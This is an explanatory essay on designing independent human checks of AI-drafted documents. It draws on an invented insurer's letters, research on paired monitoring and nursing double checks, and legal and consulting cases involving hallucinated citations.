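One option is to produce less. *the final bottleneck*, a programmer's blog post from February 2026, mentions an open-source project that automatically closes code submissions unless they come from trusted contributors. Another option is to reserve senior review for changes that affect things like revenue or legal compliance, as Wharton recommends. If the invented insurer's checkers have 30 hours a week between them, they can check 450 letters at four minutes each, and the other 550 must either wait or go out without the same check.

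Little is known about the results at Amazon, and there seem to be no public figures on whether the 90-day reset reduced outages. The memo to engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, but finds that they correlate well with the results that matter. In December an AWS speaker said that teams which changed their working habits for AI slowed down at first and later saw a median fourfold improvement in how fast they released code, MarketBeat reports.

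### Choosing the checker

Amazon's reported rule required a senior engineer, and its rule for production access requires a peer, though The Stack pointed out that the company had not said who counts as one. Being senior or a peer is not enough to make someone a good checker. That also depends on what they know about the output, whether they can refuse it, how much time they have and what they stand to gain from approving it.

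The checker's knowledge has to be about the specific output being checked. A senior engineer from another department might not have known that the wiki was outdated, but a junior engineer who worked on that system every day might have. At the insurer, a claims handler who uses the current deductibles every day may be better at spotting a wrong one than the head of the legal department, but the lawyer would be the better choice for a letter that depends on the meaning of an exclusion clause.

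A checker has authority to refuse only if rejecting a letter stops its release. If the maker's manager can release it anyway, the checker has only given advice. The insurer should decide in advance who settles disagreements, preferably someone who is not responsible for getting the letters out on time. Having people check their own boss's work is also unwise, even if the software lets them reject it.

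Checkers need hours set aside for the work, because distrusting AI doesn't ensure that they check its output. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells code-scanning software, so it has an interest in the result. However, an analyst also told TechTarget that developers at some of his clients were giving AI too much latitude because they were under pressure to deliver faster. The insurer's 67 hours of checking a week are close to two full-time jobs. If it divides that work among handlers whose weeks are already full, they will probably not spend four minutes on each letter.

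Some people have an obvious personal interest in approving work. A sales manager who earns commission on a deal should not approve it, and a team leader with a target for letters sent per day should not check letters. Other interests are easier to miss. The manager who persuaded the company to buy the AI system may not want to find many errors in its drafts. Two handlers who check each other's letters all day have a reason to be lenient, since each will soon have their own letters checked by the other.

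The people who know most about a letter tend to work in the team that has to send it, so an expert checker is often close to the maker. Where the main concern is honest error, expertise should usually come first, because an outsider may not recognise a wrong clause. For refunds and other payments, fraud is a greater worry and the amounts are easy to compare with the records, so it makes more sense to choose a checker from outside the team.

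Holiday cover can undo this separation of duties. When the usual checker is away, the obvious replacement is a handler who already knows the letters, and that handler may still have permission to approve them months later. BDO lists temporary access among the changes that can create new conflicts between annual reviews. The insurer can set such permissions to expire on the day the usual checker returns, and bar the stand-in from approving any letter they prompted or edited.

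## Making the second check independent of the first

The cost of €286 for each error found by the insurer's second checker depends on that checker catching 70% of the errors the first one missed, the same share they would catch in letters nobody had checked. This is true only if the two checkers' misses are independent, which means that the errors the first checker missed are no harder for the second to find than any others.

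### How many errors get past both checkers

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the miss rates of two checkers when each works alone. If their misses are independent,

share of errors both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂

For two checkers who each miss 30%, this is 9%, or 4.5 of the insurer's 50 errors. If the two tend to miss the same errors, the share is larger:

share of errors both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

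Here *r* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. For the insurer, the square root is 0.21, so about one more faulty letter goes out each week for every 0.1 increase in *r*.

Suppose the second checker finds only 30% of the 15 errors that the first one missed. The second check then catches 4.5 errors, at a cost of €667 each, and the other 10.5 (21% of the 50) go out uncorrected. Putting 21% into the formula gives an *r* of about 0.57.

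| Correlation *r* | Errors the second checker adds | Errors that go out | Cost per added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 4.5 | €286 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 7.1 | €381 |
| 0.57 | 4.5 | 10.5 | €667 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | n/a |

The second checker in the €667 case may be just as capable as before. Working alone, that checker would still catch 35 of the 50 errors, but the first checker already catches 30.5 of those. If the insurer tested its checkers separately, both would score 70% and the overlap would not show.

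A shared source alone can produce a correlation this high. Suppose ten of the 50 errors come from wrong entries in the claims record, and both checkers compare the letters with that record. Neither can find these ten, because the letters match the record. If each checker independently finds 35 of the other 40, both still score 70%, but about 10.6 errors get past both of them. More time or a more diligent colleague would hardly reduce that number. To find the ten, somebody would have to compare the letters with another source, such as the repair bill the customer sent in.

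Both formulas assume that one objection is enough to stop a letter. If both checkers must object to stop it, two independent checkers let through 51% of the errors, far more than either would alone.

### Two people watching the same machine

In much of the experimental work on paired checking, people supervised simulated machines. This work shows how a second person can fail to help, but its numbers may not apply to people reading letters.

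Skitka's *Automation*, a report on NASA-funded research, describes a simple flight simulation. Students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Some also had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond. In a first study with 80 students, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aid still improved overall results, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89.

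A second study compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. This time the aid left six events unannounced and also gave six wrong instructions. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

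The set-up may explain some of this, because the second student had 75 multiplication questions to work on during the flight and only the first could press the buttons. A colleague who checks letters between their own cases is in a similar position. Skitka counted each crew's errors but did not record what each student looked at, so it is unclear whether the second students missed the problems or noticed them and kept quiet.

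Skitka's group also tried telling students that they must verify every instruction, and adding the word "Verify" to the display. Neither had a significant effect. Students who were taught about the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Such training might therefore help an insurer's checkers question a wrong amount, but there is less reason to expect it to help them notice a missing clause.

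### When somebody else is also responsible

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), the psychologists Cymek, Jahn and Manzey of the Technische Universität Berlin measured how people checked an automated system. They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant. One task was to compare the system's diagnoses with the raw data, 144 times over about 48 minutes. Some participants did this task alone, while others shared it with a partner and knew that only the team's result would count.

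People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. The pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant.

Based on these averages, two people who each check 85 of 144 diagnoses independently should cover about 119 between them, so the real partners left the same diagnoses unchecked no more often than chance would predict. If both had worked as hard as the people on their own, they would have covered about 137. The pairs fell short because each person did less, which is social loafing, and *r* contributed little. Hiding the partners' work from each other wouldn't have solved this, since they already sat behind dividers and were not allowed to talk.

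The automated system never failed in that experiment, so there were no errors to find. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments that also measured how many failures people detected. People who shared the task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair together did no better than one person. People who worked in pairs but expected individual feedback afterwards checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs did better than a single person.

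If the insurer's checkers lost a quarter of their catch rate in the same way, each would catch 52.5% of the errors instead of 70%. Two of them would let 11.3 errors through even if their misses were independent. One careful checker working alone would let through only 3.7 more, so the insurer would be paying about €806 for each additional error caught. This is worse than the case in which both checkers kept up their effort but their misses had a correlation of 0.57.

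An organisation that adds another reviewer after every mistake could eventually end up with a less reliable check than it started with. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who assumed that each additional person lowers everyone's individual reliability by about 15%. On that assumption, crews of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger crews become less reliable.

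However, sharing responsibility does not always cancel the benefit of a second check. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites a 2020 review, which concluded that having two people read the same screening images can improve outcomes compared with having one.

### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, often requiring two nurses to verify a drug before one gives it to the patient. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital.

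The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses completed one for 93.5% of them, so a count of signatures would have shown high compliance. But only 36 of the checks, or 1% of the doses, were independent. In 3,296 cases, the check was what the researchers call "primed": one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, for instance by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation.

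Where the hospital required double checks, they made no significant difference to errors. The best estimate was an 11% reduction in the odds of an error, but the plausible range ran from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase, so a modest benefit is still possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show what truly independent checking would achieve.

The results were better where double checks were optional. Nurses chose to make one for 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these. People may check more attentively when they see a reason to. But nurses who ask for a second opinion may be more careful in general, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, more than the four minutes that the invented insurer allows for a letter.

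The wider research is weak. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated only three as good. None measured harm to patients. One of the good studies observed 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. Another reported only how often nurses followed the rules.

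The third was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Where policy required a double check, 33% noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% where it required a single check. For the wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. These differences are large but uncertain, because the groups were small and one gave insulin while the other gave midazolam, a sedative. Nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy.

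In the same simulation, independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones did. Koyama and colleagues also note that some junior nurses did not correct a senior colleague's mistake, and doubt that checks in real hospitals are ever fully independent, since the second nurse knows whose work it is and may trust that person's experience.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient safety organisation, objected to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. ISMP accepts that good studies are lacking but defends independent double checks if hospitals choose carefully where to use them. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because most of the evidence against double checks concerns primed ones, and there is very little evidence either way about independent ones.

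Nurses often have practical reasons for cutting a check short. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and a lack of available colleagues made double-checking harder. Some nurses also saw little risk in the dose. The review recommends that hospitals define what an independent check is, require it mainly in higher-risk situations and provide the staff for it.

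A double check needs a definition because people can agree to do one without agreeing on what it involves. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which only 48% did. An instruction to "double-check the letter" is vaguer than a seven-step list, so the insurer's checkers will probably interpret it in very different ways.

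### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a US bankruptcy case for clients who were winding down Prince Global Holdings, part of a Cambodian conglomerate. The motion contained invented and misquoted legal authorities, which Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing law firm, noticed. On 18 April Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich sent the judge a letter of apology with a list of corrections.

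Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections to the motion and several related documents. The errors include wrong volume numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cases cited. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the letter, in which the firm attributes some of the mistakes to human error and says that only the motion contained errors from AI.

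The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and the modules told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual also required them to check every citation independently. But according to the letter, whoever prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the firm's general process for reviewing citations then missed both the AI's errors and the human ones.

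CNA calls this process a "secondary review", but the letter does not identify the reviewers or state whether they opened the cited cases, how much time they had, or whether they knew that the drafter had used AI. The legal journalist David Lat concluded that an associate must have made the mistakes, although Dietderich took responsibility and blamed nobody else.

Several explanations fit these facts, and each would call for a different remedy. If the reviewer assumed the drafter had already verified the citations, the firm has a problem with shared responsibility. If the reviewer checked only the format of the citations, the task was too narrow. If the emergency left no time to open the cases, a stricter policy would not help unless somebody also had the power to delay the filing. More training seems unlikely to help whichever explanation is right, since the existing training already covered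 invented citations.

The opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller, had advantages that an internal reviewer may lack. They had no reason to trust the drafter, and finding a false citation would help their client. Skill alone probably doesn't explain their success, because the firm had missed AI errors earlier in the year. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that a lawyer at another firm had used AI for a joint filing in a case against Amazon, and Boies Schiller, working on the same side, failed to catch the invented material. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that people check more carefully when they don't trust the maker.

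Outsiders also can't tell from the affair how often Sullivan & Cromwell's review fails. They heard about this filing because the review missed its errors, and they would not have heard about any filings whose errors it caught.

### Hiding the first verdict

The insurer's software should hide the first checker's verdict, comments and edits until the second checker has entered a verdict, so that the second check is blind. Asking people not to look is not enough. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes British systems for reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in which the second reader can choose to see the first reader's opinion.

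The same paper reports that blind readers find more cancers than readers who know the first verdict, but also call more women back for tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of one region of the Netherlands, reports that adding a second blind reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings, and the share of women called back from 3.0% to 3.6%. For every extra cancer found, six or seven women without cancer were also called back.

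The insurer should also expect more false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 2% of the 945 sound letters, one checker produces about 19 false alarms a week and two independent checkers produce about 37. Someone has to settle these disagreements. In European breast screening, a third reader usually does this, which reduces the number of women called back and misses few additional cancers. The third person does not need to be blind, and at the insurer they would work faster if they could see both checkers' reasons.

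Even if the software hides the first checker's verdict, the second checker can infer it from the timing if they receive only letters that the first has approved. The insurer can avoid this by giving both checkers the original draft at the same time. This is also faster, and it shows which errors each person found. The drawback is that the second checker also reviews letters that the first would have sent back, although at the insurer these are only about 35 factually wrong letters in 1,000, plus any false alarms.

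Checking in sequence makes more sense when the first checker's corrections also need checking, or when a specialist sees only the difficult cases. Either way, the second checker should still form a view of the letter before reading the first checker's notes.

Blind checkers can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 25 of the insurer's errors are obvious, so each checker catches 95% of them, and the other 25 are subtle, so each catches 45%. Each checker still catches 70% overall. But even if neither influences the other, about 7.6 errors get past both instead of 4.5, and nearly all of them are subtle. The insurer would need a checker with different knowledge or a different method to find these.

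### Dividing the work or repeating it

The insurer could have one person check the figures and dates and the other check the policy clauses and the reasons given, instead of having both check the whole letter. Each would then have four minutes for half the work and nobody else to rely on for that half. In the Berlin experiments, people with sole responsibility checked more.

The drawback of dividing the work is that each error has only one chance of being caught. Two independent checkers together catch 91% of the errors, so to match them, each person would have to catch 91% of the errors in their own half. Two checkers with a correlation of 0.57 together catch only 79%, so dividing the work is better than using them if each person catches more than 79%. Dividing the work is therefore more attractive where the insurer can't make its checkers independent.

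When the check is divided, both checkers could miss some faults. A letter may state the right amount and quote the right clause, but the clause may not justify the amount. The letter may also leave out the customer's right to appeal, which neither checker was looking for. The insurer could make one of them responsible for checking the whole letter, including against a list of what it must contain. Divided checks would also fit poorly with the AI Act's rule on biometric matches, which requires two people to verify the same match.

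For high-risk letters, the insurer can combine the two approaches. Both checkers might verify the amount, the recipient and the decision, where an error would do the most harm, and divide the remaining checks between them.

### Checking against the source

A checker who reads a letter for plausibility can catch a nonsensical sentence but not a believable wrong date. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. In February 2026, after later filings contained more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client. Looking up the 60 citations would have exposed the invented cases, which any number of further readings might have missed.

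The order in which the checker reads the documents also matters. Someone who reads "your deductible is €300" before opening the policy already has a number in mind, like a nurse who has just heard the dose. The second checker could instead open the policy first, enter the deductible in a form and let the software compare it with the letter. This takes longer than ticking a box, but the checker has to find the figure to fill in the form.

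The two checkers should use different sources where they can. If the first compares the letter with the claims record, the second could compare it with the policy and the documents the customer sent in. That would catch the ten errors in the earlier example that came from the record itself. Checking against these documents may be too slow for all 1,000 letters, but the insurer could do it for large settlements and refusals, where wrong data would do the most damage.

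### Giving each checker their own results

In the 2018 Berlin experiments, expecting individual feedback was enough to keep people checking, which suggests a simple remedy for social loafing. The insurer can record each checker's verdict separately and tell the checkers in advance that they will see their own results. Recording a single approval under a team's name would remove that incentive.

Judging checkers by errors alone is slow, because a checker may read dozens of letters before meeting one. Effort is easier to observe. In experiments on inspecting images for rare targets, Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, recorded how long people looked at each image and how much of it they inspected. The insurer could similarly record whether a checker opened the policy before approving a letter, which would reveal if someone had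 approved 50 letters in ten minutes without checking any of them against a policy.

Checkers will adapt to whatever the insurer measures. If it counts only the errors they catch, they have a reason to flag every doubtful letter. If it measures how long they have the policy open, they may leave it open while they do something else. Checkers will find it harder to do well without checking properly if the insurer gives them feedback on both missed errors and false alarms, with examples from their own letters.

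## Making sure the approved version is the one released

Two independent checkers can't protect a customer if the insurer sends a different version of the letter from the one they approved. If each checker catches 70% of the errors, together they catch 45.5 of the 50 factual errors a week, and a claims handler corrects them. But the faulty drafts may still be in the folder. If the insurer mistakenly sends the old draft of one corrected letter in ten, about 4.5 more faulty letters go out, doubling the number of errors that reach customers. The mix-up is harmless for letters that nobody corrected, because the draft and final version are identical.

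In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer blamed such a mix-up for false citations in a document he filed with Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal. He said he normally has AI software write the first draft and then verifies every citation. This time, he said, he had removed the false citations but made his final edits in the wrong file, and so filed the AI's first draft. The court did not accept this excuse and referred him to the Florida Bar. It added that even the version he said he had meant to file left out well-established law against his argument.

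Such explanations are hard to verify. National Law Review's *BUSTED- TCPA Defense Lawyer Caught Using GenAI* describes another 2026 case, in which a lawyer whose brief contained six inaccurate citations also said he had filed the wrong draft. His revised brief contained another false citation. If his account was true, either lawyer could have proved it with a dated record of the version he had approved.

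Sometimes the right document goes out with extra text in it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI-Related Glitch in Filing by Montana Public Defender, Recent Congressional Candidate* (2026) describes a motion whose first pages were in order but were followed by several pages of two other motions, apparently written by AI. One of these began "Below is concise motion language you can drop into". An official at the public defender's office said the text was there by accident. Anyone who had read the finished file to the end would have noticed the extra pages.

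### Two court orders that skipped their review

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew error-ridden decisions that their staff had prepared with AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, references to people who did not appear in the case, and fake quotations attributed to defendants.

Both judges explained what had happened in letters that October. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case. The judge's policy prohibited this, but he had told his staff about it only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in Mississippi had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, a short-term court order that stops someone from acting.

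Drafts in both offices normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. Both judges say an early draft went onto the docket, the court's official record, before any of this review had happened. So the two cases aren't evidence that the normal review was bad at finding AI errors. Neither judge explains how the draft got onto the docket. Someone may have picked the wrong file, or believed that a colleague had finished the review, and these mistakes would call for different remedies.

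Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print all the cited cases from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach them to the final draft. Neals put his ban on generative AI into writing and says he strengthened his multi-level review, but doesn't say how.

An additional review can't catch errors in a draft that skips review. Even if Wingate had had his second-clerk rule in July 2025, somebody could still have docketed the early draft by mistake. Attaching printed cases may be the better remedy, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and a draft with no cases attached is visibly unfinished even to someone who hasn't read it. But this would stop a release only if the person docketing the order had to check for the attachments and could refuse to docket it without them. Wingate does not mention such a rule.

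Defence lawyers pointed out the errors in the New Jersey opinion 22 days after its release, while Wingate replaced his order after three days. Both judges removed the faulty version from public view, noted the removal on the docket, and had the clerk's office keep a copy. An insurer that has to recall a letter could do the same, so that customers don't go on relying on the wrong version and the insurer still knows exactly what it told them.

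### Deloitte's late work on citations

The consultancy Deloitte says people reviewed the AI's output before the firm delivered its report to Australia's employment department in July 2025. The department had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the IT system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of people on unemployment benefits. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) gives the report's price as A$439,000. Seven weeks after the report was delivered, a journalist asked about cited works that did not seem to exist. Much of the correspondence that followed is now public under Australia's freedom of information law.

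On 2 September Deloitte (2025) told the finance department that its team had used AI tools near the end of the project for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, and completing and formatting the citations. Staff gave the tool the list of sources and the draft citations, and told it to follow a style guide. A review of the AI output corrected some errors but missed others.

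Completing a citation is riskier than formatting it, because a language model can invent a missing title, year or page number. A checker who thinks of the whole task as formatting will probably look for misplaced commas rather than invented details.

The resulting errors were serious. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include the journalist's questions. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. It also misspelt the name of a judge it quoted, and attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

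The emails also show a tight schedule. On Tuesday 1 July the department sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues", including three footnotes with links to missing pages. Deloitte had Thursday to deal with edits and formatting and remove the "draft" watermark, and was due to deliver the report on Friday. A source with a dead link may be invented, so there is good reason to look it up, which takes longer than repairing the link.

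Deloitte and the employment department disagree about what the firm disclosed. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the "nature and cause" of the errors. The employment department's deputy secretary, Rishniw (2025), replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once but had never said AI was the cause. She asked the firm to correct its statement in writing. A press statement that Deloitte drafted on 22 August fits her account. In it, the firm did not mention AI and attributed the errors to "a few titles" that did not fully match their sources. Somebody at Deloitte may still have told the department more in a later conversation.

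Nobody disputes that the department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. But Rishniw distinguished that use from the work on the citations and the case summary, and wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

Deloitte's accounts are also hard to reconcile. In September the firm wrote that the review of the AI output had followed its training and policies. In October its chief executive apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements could be true if somebody read the citations but did not compare each one with its source. A record of who compared which citations with their sources would settle the question.

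Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11 at Rishniw's request, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The firm's chief risk officer then directed a full review of the report. Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September and said the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. That version also needed correcting, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page notes that an updated report replaced it in February 2026.

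### Quotations that neither person had verified

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, which a California appeal court decided in July 2026, a lawyer and his paralegal misunderstood each other, and a brief went to the court with invented quotations on points that mattered to the appeal. The paralegal had verified all the sources in an earlier draft. The lawyer then used AI to add quotations during breaks in another trial. He says he asked her to verify the additions too, but after a short exchange she believed he had already done it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* reproduces much of the opinion.

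The court accepted that the lawyer had not meant to mislead it, but found both his and the paralegal's statements vague about how the misunderstanding arose. It also said he should have seen a warning sign in the fact that the quotations made exactly the point he needed, yet he had not found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court.

The court also held that the lawyer's plan would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had verified every quotation. Guidance from the State Bar of California requires a lawyer to review AI output for accuracy before it goes to a court, and this lawyer had never planned to read the cases himself or have another lawyer read them. Leaving the job to a paralegal was even less appropriate because the lawyer was busy with a trial.

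Where the law makes a particular person responsible for reading something, a second person's check can't replace that reading. The paralegal's check would therefore not have been enough, even though she would have been a second person and might well have found the invented quotations. An insurer required to have a qualified claims assessor consider each refusal, for example, would need to record the assessor's own check as well as the second checker's.

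The lawyer withdrew the quotations more than three months after he realised that nobody had verified them, and a few days before the hearing. The court ordered him to pay $1,500. According to California Attorney's Fees' *Appeal Sanctions, Paralegal Time, Reasonableness Of Fees*, he also had to report the matter to the State Bar.

### A procedure for release

These failures suggest five steps:

1. Freeze the version. Produce the document in its final form and lock it before the check starts.
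2. Record what each checker verified and which source they used.
3. Reopen the approval after any change, including formatting.
4. Have the software refuse to release anything except the approved version.
5. Decide in advance how to handle an emergency.

The table shows what each step would probably have changed.

| Step | The two court orders | Deloitte's report | The *Del Biaggio* brief |
|---|---|---|---|
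| Freeze the version | Staff could have told the early drafts from a final order | The AI work on citations would have had to come before the check | The paralegal could have seen that her check covered an older draft |
| Record each check | An empty record would have shown that nobody had reviewed the draft | A checker would have had to find a source for each citation, including the two books that don't exist | The late quotations would have had no checker's name beside them |
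| Reopen approval after changes | No effect, because nobody had approved the drafts | A new check, if the AI work came after an approval; Deloitte does not say whether it did | A new check of the added quotations |
| Refuse unapproved versions | Neither draft could have reached the docket | Little effect, because Deloitte meant to send this version | The brief would have had to wait for that check |
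| Emergency route | Possibly useful for the restraining order, if time was short | Deloitte could have delivered late or left out doubtful citations | The lawyer could have left out the late quotations |

A block on unapproved versions would have helped the two judges most, provided that nobody could mark a draft as approved without reviewing it. It would have helped Deloitte least, because Deloitte could have frozen, approved and released its report with the invented books still in it. The approval record would have been more useful in that case.

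### Freezing the version

Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that a later change is visible. Software can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even a comma produces a different code. The insurer's system would store the hash of the letter the checkers approved, calculate the hash of the outgoing letter just before sending it, and stop the letter if the two codes differed.

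Harmless changes also alter the hash, such as converting a letter from Word to PDF or a date field updating itself. The insurer should therefore create the final PDF first and have the checkers read that. It should also fill in the customer's name, address and figures before the check. If the checkers approve a template and the software adds these details later, nobody has checked whether the details belong to the right customer.

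A hash covers only the file itself. If a letter links to a web page with the policy terms, somebody can change the page after approval without changing the letter's hash. Attaching a copy is safer for terms that matter to the decision.

The block also has to be hard to get around. In a New York case described in National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. A system that treated his login as approval would have accepted them all.

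A small office can get much of the same protection without special software by keeping approved files in a folder that only the checkers can add to, and telling the releaser to send files only from there. When the checkers add an approved file, they should also delete or archive the rejected drafts, so that nobody finds an old version first.

### Recording what each person verified

A review record is more useful if it lists each important fact or citation with its source, the person who looked it up and the result. A tick beside "checked" would not have helped in *Del Biaggio*, because the paralegal could honestly have ticked it for the earlier draft and the lawyer could have assumed that her tick also covered the new quotations.

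For a letter from the insurer refusing a claim, one line might show that the first checker compared the €300 deductible with the policy. Another might show that the second checker compared the date of the damage with the customer's claim form. If the line for the exclusion clause is empty, the letter can't go out, and neither checker can assume the other has checked it. The software should hide these entries, like the verdicts, until both checkers have finished.

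The Australian department's emails include a spreadsheet of this kind, made after the errors came to light. It lists each of the report's references with a finding, notes and often a link to the source. Deloitte's final report cites a 2017 ombudsman's report in five footnotes, each time with the wrong number, but the spreadsheet marks three of these footnotes for review and the other two as accurate. Grouping identical citations and checking each group once would have avoided the inconsistency and saved work.

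Keeping a full record for all 1,000 letters would cost an extra €1,500 per week if it added two minutes to each check, assuming one check per letter at the same hourly cost. The insurer could keep full records only for refusals and large settlements, and record just the recipient and amount for routine letters.

### Checking again after a change

Every late edit should reopen the approval, even if most are trivial, because the person making an edit is badly placed to judge whether it matters. Deloitte's team may have been in this position when it treated the citations as a publishing task. Software should compare the new version with the approved one and highlight every difference, so that a checker can see what changed without relying on the editor's description.

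Highlighting the changes also makes the new check cheaper. Suppose the insurer's staff edit 100 letters a week after approval, and one edit in 100 introduces a material error. A full check takes four minutes per letter and costs €300 a week, or €429 per error caught if the checker catches 70% of errors. If checking only the highlighted changes takes one minute per letter and the catch rate stays at 70%, the cost per error caught falls to €107.

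However, highlighting shows only the text that was edited, so it can miss errors that an edit causes elsewhere. If someone corrects a repair cost from €800 to €900 but forgets the total at the end of the letter, the total will be wrong but not highlighted. The checker should therefore see the changes within the whole letter and look for other passages that depend on them.

A correction can grow to include other edits. When Deloitte corrected its report, it fixed the citations and the case summary, but also made grammatical and structural edits to the main text. It sent the department a marked-up copy, so the department's staff could check these edits without rereading the whole report.

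### An emergency route

If the procedure has no emergency route, people will bypass it when a deadline is close. Wingate's restraining order went onto the docket on a Sunday, though he does not blame time pressure. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion with the invented authorities was an emergency filing.

The quickest safe option is often to remove whatever nobody has verified. In *Del Biaggio*, the lawyer could have taken out the quotations added late and relied on the sources his paralegal had checked. He would have lost little, since the court found the rest of his appeal argument sound.

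If the doubtful passage has to stay, a named manager who did not make the document should decide whether it can go out. The checker should be able to approve only the parts they had time to check, such as the recipient and the amount, and refuse the rest. Otherwise they may have to answer for work they barely saw. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a lawyer said he had received a brief with invented authorities at the last minute. The judge fined his two colleagues but not him, though the judge still found that he had broken the rules of professional conduct.

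The insurer can finish the check on the next working day and write to the customer if it finds an error. This is reasonable when the insurer can reverse the mistake, such as an underpayment, but not when the letter contains medical details. The insurer should also count how often staff use the emergency route. If 100 of its 1,000 letters a week go out as emergencies, it probably has too few checkers.

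## Using an AI model as one of the checkers

A second person who reads all 1,000 letters costs the insurer €3,000 a week. An AI reviewer would cost far less. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about 30 US cents per paper for the AI model that found the most errors in a set of psychology papers. If it cost €0.10 for a model to read a letter and its claim file, the week's letters would cost €100.

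Checking the AI reviewer's flags costs more than having it read the letters. Suppose it reads the letters after the first checker, finds 40% of the 15 remaining errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other letters. A person then spends four minutes on each of about 55 flagged letters. The check costs about €266 and catches 6 errors, or €44 per error, compared with €286 per error for a second person. Even if the AI reviewer found only one of the 15 errors, catching it would cost about €251.

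Price is therefore a poor reason to leave out an AI reviewer. The bigger risks are that it misses the same errors as the maker, and that the human checkers pay less attention because an AI is also reviewing the work.

### What the reviewer receives and may decide

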